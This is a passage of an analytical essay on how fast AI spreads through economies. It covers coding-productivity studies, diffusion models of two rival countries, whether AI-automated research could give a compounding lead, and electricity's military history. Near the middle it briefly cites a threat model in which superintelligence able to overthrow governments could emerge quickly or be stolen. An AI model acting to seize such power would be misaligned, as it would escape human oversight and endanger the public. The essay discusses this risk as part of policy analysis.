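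They have also qualified the argument over time. In the guide they accepted that immediate access to new models had removed one cause of delay and had probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also said that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. But *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a break with the past occurs, and named self-improvement as a possible cause. This exception is significant because many supporters of a race expect self-improvement.

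Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI spreads. But they treat bottlenecks as something to reform. If AI finds promising drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, governments could look for safe ways to speed up the trials. How fast AI spreads in a country would then depend partly on how willing the country is to change its rules.

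### From more code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for fast diffusion because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares what each developer produced after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer produced a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

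The study covered three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; collaborative agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task on their own. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 percent. Adding collaborative agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The effect on finished software was much smaller.

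| Measure of output | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains. People still have to review the code, decide what to include and prepare it for release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In a simple version with one stage, where code and human effort count equally:

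output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If both inputs start at 1 and the amount of code doubles, output rises by about 21 percent. With unlimited code, it rises by only about 26 percent.

Users also have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need longer to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

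The figure for releases is probably a poor guide to the most advanced agents. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 article for MIT Sloan, Brian Eastwood notes that the researchers did not calculate the autonomous agents' effect on releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. The 30 percent therefore comes from the two older kinds of tool. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be where agents help most with integration.

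*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company for long enough to see it reorganise. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from before most of them used AI until April 2026.

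The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the order came, but it rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and kept growing as the developer used AI more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46 percent to AI, less than the doubling in the raw figures. Some of their other methods gave much smaller estimates. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

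Reviewing the code became the bottleneck, as Demirer and colleagues would predict, and the company mostly responded by using less human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that a company can ease human bottlenecks within months when it is free to change its procedures. Reversals are a crude measure of quality, though, and a bank or an aircraft maker might not have the same freedom.

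AI's effect also varied with the age of the code. Output rose by 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The contrast resembles the one between new electric factories and old mills that attached a motor to their line shafts. Most large employers have a lot of old software, so they would probably gain less than a company with many new projects and unlimited AI budgets.

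### Whether agents already replace skills

In the company that He and colleagues studied, ordinary engineers gained 27 percent from AI and the more senior grades gained about 40 percent, though the differences were not statistically significant. If AI made experience unnecessary, junior engineers should have gained more than senior ones. Managers gained most, at 86 percent, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute again. Demirer and colleagues, however, found larger effects among less active developers. Nearly everyone in both studies already worked with software, so neither study shows what an agent can do for a firm with no engineers.

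Employers' behaviour suggests that they still need skilled people. The RIETI account reports that American firms using AI were shifting from routine clerical jobs towards skilled technical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI sending engineers to customers such as the farm equipment maker John Deere to fit its models to the customer's work. If agents could do this alone, OpenAI would have little reason to send engineers. That was in 2025, however, and agents have become much more capable since.

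For now, AI seems to let each skilled person serve more firms without replacing them. In the earlier calculation, that would shorten the wait everywhere, but the country with more engineers would keep some advantage. The useful skills may also be changing, because when agents write most of the code, engineers spend more of their time deciding what to build and judging whether it works. Training in those skills could remain scarce for longer.

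### Wide use, light use and productivity

The same gap between first use and depth of use appears across the economy. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption among American firms as widespread but shallow. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that adoption is growing rapidly while most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

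The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of measures. Working hours are indeed a poor measure of agents' work. An employee might spend five minutes giving an agent a task that takes it all night, and a survey of hours would record only the five minutes. As agents take over longer tasks, these surveys will increasingly understate how much work AI does.

Productivity figures avoid that problem because they include output no matter who or what produced it, but so far they show little effect from AI. Furman calculates that by the third quarter of 2026, data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom had raised American output by about 0.6 percent. That increase came from spending, and would have appeared even if nobody had used the data centres productively. Furman believes AI is also starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable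 and not large".

A more optimistic view, reported in Ma's *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (February 2026), is that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that firms were entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Carollo and colleagues think most of the recent improvement began before generative AI had spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07 percent. One year of this measure is very noisy, so it is better evidence against a boom than evidence that AI has had no effect.

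Small effects after four years are to be expected even if AI later turns out to matter a great deal. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that general-purpose technologies usually become more capable first, then are adopted, and then produce measurable productivity gains.

Furman's description of individual firms is more informative than the national total. Feng Difan's *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Furman thinks most firms have not used AI on a large scale. He thinks some are temporarily less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use it, while perhaps 10 percent have worked it out and gained substantially. Furman expects the others to follow, but even then he forecasts that American productivity growth will rise only from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year,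 far below the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

The evidence suggests that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, though not as fast as you might guess from the number of users. A willing company can change how it writes software in under a year. It's harder to say how long an average firm will take, because most have barely begun. AI seems more likely to take one or two decades to spread through the whole economy than five years or fifty, but nobody has measured this.

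### The two countries with fast diffusion

A faster version of the earlier two-country example shows how much this matters. Country A still starts three years before country B, which is better at diffusion, and the full gain in output is still 40 percent. But everything after each country's start now happens ten times as fast, so k is 2 instead of 0.2. A reaches the halfway point in year 3 instead of year 30. B needs two years from its start instead of 20, so it reaches the halfway point in year 5 instead of year 23.

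| Year | Adopted share, A | Gain in output, A | Adopted share, B | Gain in output, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 35.2% | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 39.9% | 88.1% | 35.2% |
| 7 | almost 100% | 40.0% | 98.2% | 39.3% |

Here A pulls ahead, whereas B did in the slow version. In year 4, A's economy is about 29 percent larger than B's. But the gap in their gains stays above 10 percentage points for only about three years, and by year 7 it has almost disappeared.

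A's head start matters more when diffusion is faster, because B's advantage shrinks while the head start stays the same. In the slow version, B took ten years less than A to reach the halfway point, which more than made up for starting three years late. When both countries speed up tenfold, B saves only one year. They reach the halfway point at the same time if diffusion is about 3.3 times as fast as in the slow version, and at any higher speed A gets there first.

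Three years is a long head start by current standards, since Chinese models now seem to be only months behind American ones. If B starts six months after A and diffusion is ten times as fast, B reaches the halfway point in year 2.5. By year 3, B has gained about 29 percent and A only 20. So the country that is better at diffusion can overtake a pioneer with a short lead, even when diffusion is very fast.

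Differences in intensity of use would outlast the head start here too. If A uses the technology only half as intensively as B, A is still well ahead in year 4, but B catches up around year 5 and is about 16 percent larger by year 7.

The United States is not on the fast path if one counts from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By July 2026, a country on A's path would have had about four-fifths of its eventual gain. Furman told Feng that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. If that were four-fifths of the full effect, AI would eventually raise output by only about 0.6 percent, which hardly anyone in this debate believes. It is far more likely that most of the gain is still to come. If one counts instead from the first capable agents, it is too early to rule out a fast path.

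Furman also doubts that a temporary lead would let one country keep the gains. Interviewed for Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), Furman expected China and the United States to keep learning from and copying each other, and most users to manage well with models far short of the best. People can switch chatbots more easily than they could leave Facebook, where all their friends were. For A's lead to last in the fast version, A would have to keep the technology from B, or use its few years ahead to produce something B couldn't soon copy.

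## Whether a frontier lead in AI can compound

A country that leads in AI could use its lead to build something its rivals can't soon copy, most obviously better AI. Earlier general-purpose technologies did little to improve themselves. Factories used electric motors to make more electric motors, but engineers still had to design better ones. If AI systems take over AI research, the country with the best systems might also improve them fastest, and its lead would grow instead of fading.

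This argument for a compounding lead has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do most or all AI research.
2. Progress in AI then speeds up.
3. The leader's advantage over its rivals grows.
4. Rivals can't copy the leader's systems or methods in time.
5. The leader turns its advantage into economic or strategic dominance.

The conclusion depends on all five being true. If each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. A government could still reasonably worry about a one in three chance that another country will dominate it.

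*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, illustrates the argument. AI agents take over research at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and by the autumn of 2027 they make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. By then Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models, and China's leading company is only about two months behind. But at 50 times the old pace, OpenBrain makes more than eight years of ordinary progress in two months. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War relies on the same calculation.

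### The condition for acceleration

Automating AI research would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Better AI can do more research, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which effect would be stronger if software improved but the number of chips stayed fixed.

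Their simplest example has one AI system writing one research paper a month. After two papers it has doubled its own efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies can write them in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long, and mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit within eight months. If every doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing.

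The dividing line is a doubling of the work required. Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in capability each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Their definition implies that

length of one doubling ÷ length of the doubling before it = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, which produces what Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but progress can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would become about 30 times as capable within a year.

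Researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
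| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's AI, but its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either slow down or speed up. The figures also leave out some improvements, such as better ways of using a finished model, so Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a rapidly growing supply of chips, which may explain much of their progress. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about 29 percent less time at the top.

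Eth and Davidson put the probability of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI can already do all AI research, the supply of chips stays fixed and nobody chooses to slow things down. That range is sensible given how scattered the evidence is. The estimates of r measure research effort mostly by counting people, so they would be wrong if the average researcher's productivity had changed over the years.

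### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share of its own research. In September 2026 it announced that its model Claude "leads" about 26 percent of the work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share had been under 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (*Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D*, 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

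Anthropic listed about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and another copy of Claude graded how automated it was, so the assessment was hardly independent. The share of work Claude does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35 percent faster (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

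Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But Demirer and colleagues found that much more code need not mean much more finished software.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test results, including some for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

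METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

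Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

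METR's results support the claim that AI speeds up AI research. They don't yet show that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups, because over one year a one-time doubling of the pace would look much like the start of runaway acceleration. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising with each new generation of models, without a matching increase in chips or staff.

Mathematics offers more dramatic evidence of what AI can do in research. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI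 denies having seen that work. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

These results make it hard to argue that AI can't do original research. But mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well, because a computer can check a proof step by step and nobody has to run an experiment. An idea for training a better model may look excellent on paper and fail when it is tried, so testing thousands of such ideas takes thousands of experiments, some very large.

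### Chips, experiments and training time

If research requires both thinking and experiments, unlimited thinking will not produce unlimited progress. With a fixed number of experiments, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research output by only about 26 percent, assuming thinking and experiments are as hard to substitute for each other as AI-written code and human effort were in the study by Demirer and colleagues.

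Eth and Davidson reply that the same chips can run more experiments as software improves, because each experiment then needs less computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and do more of their work on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, useful experiments will need more computing power as models grow, which will offset some of these gains.

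Training also takes time. The largest models have needed months of continuous computing, and an AI that designs a better model must still wait for it to train. Eth and Davidson point out that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each one takes 90 percent as long as the last, the total stays under 20 months however many runs there are (2 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). If each takes 75 percent as long, the total stays under eight months. On this view, training would delay an explosion without preventing it, and Davidson estimates that the delay would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI up to about three times as long.

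According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year. That is useful evidence about the near future. But Anthropic is still buying chips, so the finding is weaker evidence about the much harder case in which software has to improve many times over on the chips a laboratory already has.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about how likely that case is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil put the chance of a long software-only feedback loop within three years at 10 to 20 percent, because he saw too little evidence to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects AI's other weaknesses, such as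 its need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear quickly afterwards.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil thought that automating all remote work might take about another 30 years. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040, a large change in the sceptical position in a short time. Patel argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness, but now expects superintelligence by 2030, as *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) explains.

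The two guests thought their disagreement was smaller than it sounds, because even a one in five chance would be reason enough to prepare. But the disagreement matters more for the case for racing, because a government that agrees with Kokotajlo could reasonably give up a lot of ordinary economic growth to influence who controls the first such systems, while one that agrees with Erdil should expect the economy to change first.

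### Whether the leader pulls away

Accelerating AI progress doesn't automatically lengthen a lead in time. If two countries follow the same path three months apart, they stay three months apart. But the difference between their systems grows, because three months of work produces more progress than it did before.

Eth and Davidson's example with papers can illustrate this. In the table, the leader and the follower have the same chips and both begin with an efficiency of 1, but the follower automates its research three months later. Each doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

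| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 times |
| 5.5 | 16 | 2 | 8 times |
| 6.6 | 64 | 4 | 16 times |
| 7.2 | 256 | 4 | 64 times |

When each doubling needs three times as many papers, the leader is never more than one doubling ahead, and the follower is level with it for a growing share of the time. A three-month lead therefore becomes less important in a fizzle, though it compounds in an explosion.

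The number of chips could matter more than the three months. A follower with one-seventh of the leader's chips could run only one-seventh as many AI researchers, so the doublings that take the leader eight months would take the follower 56. China has roughly one-seventh of America's computing capacity. Both countries spread their chips over several companies, so the gap between their leading laboratories may be smaller or larger. The example also exaggerates the follower's disadvantage, because a large team of researchers wastes some effort duplicating work.

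The leader's progress must also slow eventually. Software can get only so much performance out of a fixed set of chips, so r has to fall as software approaches that limit, and a follower that keeps improving will then catch up. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. If the leader reaches it within a year or two, its advantage will last only if it has already used its better AI to get something more durable, such as far more chips or power over its rivals.

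### Whether rivals can copy in time

By the simplest public measure, China is about three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models of different ages on one scale, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

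The figure depends on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but programmers could already use it on 23 October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Counted from that day, it was about 52 days behind. Willison also notes that on a different index, only one model scored higher than Kimi in October, by three points. By early December, after several American releases, the best closed models were 11 or 12 points ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

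Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, so the private tests are probably a better guide to its general ability, and the real gap may be more than half a year.

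The stability of the gap is more informative than its exact size. If an American laboratory doubled its pace while a Chinese rival three months behind kept to its old pace, the rival would be seven and a half months behind after a year. The gap has not widened like this on the public measures. In Raschka's data, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. If Anthropic's progress has sped up as much as METR thinks, Chinese companies have sped up by about as much, either by automating their own research or by copying.

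American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The Chinese commentator She Zongming writes in *Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face for Chinese Models?* (2026) that two quiet months for Chinese AI, after American laboratories introduced new defences against distillation, seemed to confirm the accusation. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, and the gap with American models shrank again. Moonshot had attributed the improvement in its previous model, K3, to its own new designs rather than distillation. One release can't settle the dispute, since Moonshot might have collected data before the defences were in place, but it suggests that blocking distillation will not be enough to hold China back.

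All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory releases a comparable model three months later after holding it for only one month, the real gap is eight months. No public data show how long each side waits.

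If a lead began to compound, the gap between publicly released models would become a worse measure of it. A model that speeds up its owner's research is worth keeping private, and rivals can't distil a model whose answers they never see. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers, so at least one laboratory believes it has methods worth copying. The public record is good evidence that rivals have quickly copied or matched released models, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same with a secret one.

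A rival could get around a laboratory's secrecy by stealing its models and research. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He argues that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. China would still need enough chips to run many copies of the stolen model, so its shortage of computing power would limit what it gained.

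A lead might also grow for commercial reasons, without an intelligence explosion. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that only real revenue will bring in further investment. The company with the most customers would then improve fastest. Diffusion would matter as well as invention, because a laboratory can get this feedback only from people who use its products.

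### From better AI to economic dominance

Even if a country gains a large lead that its rivals can't copy, its economy benefits only if better AI makes it more productive. Many people in the industry expect AI to raise productivity mainly through research. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI, 2025) cites Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis as examples. Three of the five benefits of AI that Amodei lists in one essay are advances in research.

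Erdil and Barnett argue that research has contributed too little to growth for this to be right. They estimate that it accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, research contributes about 0.4 percentage points. Even if AI doubled that contribution, growth would rise only to 2.4 percent.

They also think that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks. Besides reasoning, researchers have to plan for themselves, keep track of long projects and work with many kinds of information. By the time AI can do all of this, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and there are far more of those. Most of AI's economic value would then come from using it across the whole economy, which is close to Ding's view.

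Later events only partly fit this argument. Claude already leads a quarter of the research at one laboratory, while most American firms still use AI lightly, so AI research may be among the first jobs that AI takes over. Erdil and Barnett could reply that leading a quarter of the work is far from doing all of it. But their argument is about where most of the value comes from, so it doesn't rule out a country winning the race for research first and then owning the systems that automate everything else.

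In fields outside AI, faster thinking has so far tended to lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. A country with much better AI might have far more ideas for drugs and batteries but be unable to test them any faster, unless it also built more laboratories or its AI could predict the results.

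Ding's theory does not cover AI that automates its own invention. A compounding lead would break the theory's assumption that rivals soon obtain a new technology. But such a lead would not by itself help firms adopt AI, so a leader with poor diffusion would still need AI of high enough quality, relative to its rivals', to compensate.

The slow version of the two-country example gives a rough idea of how much more valuable country A's technology must be to match country B's gain. In year 25, it must be 2.2 times as valuable as B's. This break-even figure falls as A's firms catch up, from about 3 in year 20 to 1.6 in year 30 and 1.1 in year 40. If A also used the technology half as intensively as B, these figures would double, and A would always need a technology at least twice as valuable.

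How long a lead this requires depends on how much more valuable AI becomes as it improves. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that AI software doubles in capability four times a year. If its economic value also doubled each time, A could reach the 2.2-fold advantage with a lead of about three and a half months. America's lead would then already be almost long enough. That is hard to believe, because American companies such as Airbnb choose Chinese models for ordinary work.

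More plausibly, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the eventual gain in output, say 5 percentage points. To raise that gain from 40 percent to the 89 percent it needs, A would have to be about ten doublings ahead, or almost two and a half years at the present pace. That lead is roughly ten times the gap on Raschka's measure. A would also have to stay that far ahead, because B's firms would switch to better models whenever they could get them.

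At the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, A's laboratories would make two and a half years of progress in under three weeks. But the calculation assumes that firms already using AI benefit from every improvement at once. A hospital that takes three years to reorganise around one model can't reorganise around a new one every week, so most improvements would reach it late or never. An intelligence explosion would bring quick economic dominance only if the new systems did much of the work of diffusion themselves.

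## Whether military and cyber power follow the same pattern

Ding concedes that being first may matter more for military power than for economic growth, but he has also found that technology spreads slowly within armed forces. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021; final version in the *European Journal of International Security*, 2023) examines what electricity did for armies and navies from the 1870s to the Second World War. It treats a military branch as equivalent to an industry, and fighting effectiveness as equivalent to productivity.

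### Electricity in armies and navies

Electricity changed warfare through many separate uses. French troops turned searchlights on the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870. Telegraphs helped generals coordinate mass armies, and by 1914 about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could each fire their guns together from a central position. Few people predicted which uses would matter. Magazines described electric rays that would destroy armies, while Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

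Electricity also helped indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges to cheap electricity, though enormous wartime orders must have mattered too. Ristuccia and Solomou found that electrification brought no general surge in productivity. In response, Ding and Dafoe cite newer work by Petralia, who does find one after measuring adoption by patents instead of installed power. This is an awkward defence for Ding, who usually criticises analysts for relying on patents.

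Both effects took decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914, and Germany didn't fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

Navies also had to compete with civilian employers. Fiske complained that most of the US Navy's skilled electricians left for colleges and companies. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Drezner and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had suggested the opposite, that commercial technology spreads easily and so could narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries.

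Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia as evidence. Russia was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, against Japan in 1904. But at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to its marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt them. Germany captured 100,000 men. Russia had no leading electrical companies and bought critical components abroad.

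Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which were not a general-purpose technology. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones, so they argue that poverty and conservative officers can't be the whole explanation. But 18 submarines probably needed fewer than a thousand sailors, while an army of millions needed telephones and trained operators everywhere. The comparison may only show that a poor country can equip a small elite more easily than a mass army, whatever the technology.

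Ding and Dafoe expect AI's many improvements to communications, intelligence, logistics and manufacturing to matter more than autonomous weapons. They also expect a large pool of AI engineers to help an army more than a few star researchers would. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counted from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that technologies may now spread faster, and AI's spread since 2021 makes the 2050s look too late. Still, armed forces may adopt AI more slowly than businesses do, because an army in peacetime doesn't lose customers if it refuses to reorganise.

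### Money, reorganisation and the Prussian rifle

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) explains why some armed forces adopt an innovation more readily than others. They need enough money to buy or build it and the ability to change how they recruit, train and fight. The book's cases include aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. A carrier fleet is extremely expensive, whereas suicide bombing costs very little but requires a group to change how it operates.

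An organisation's ability to change is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a guide to their flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, argued that size would be a better guide. Ding and Dafoe add that different uses of the same technology can require different amounts of organisational change. In the case of electricity, a navy could install searchlights without changing much, but radio changed who gave the orders.

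Even a simple weapon can take a long time to spread. Prussia chose the Dreyse needle gun, an early rifle that soldiers loaded from the rear, in 1840 but didn't finish equipping its infantry until 1866. Wikipedia's *Dreyse needle gun* puts the total at 270,000 rifles, or about 10,000 a year on average. Mass production became possible only in the early 1860s. In the 1866 war with Austria, a Prussian could fire about five shots, even lying down, in the time an Austrian took to reload.

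Austria knew about the rifle because it had fought beside Prussia against Denmark two years earlier, but it had not adopted the weapon, as diffusion theory would predict. The 26-year delay is not typical of every army, though. France chose a better rifle, the Chassepot, in 1866 and had about a million by 1870, so a follower with modern factories could catch up on one weapon in four years. France still lost the war that began that year, partly because Prussia had better artillery and used its telegraphs to mobilise quickly.

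### Weapons that few people need to use

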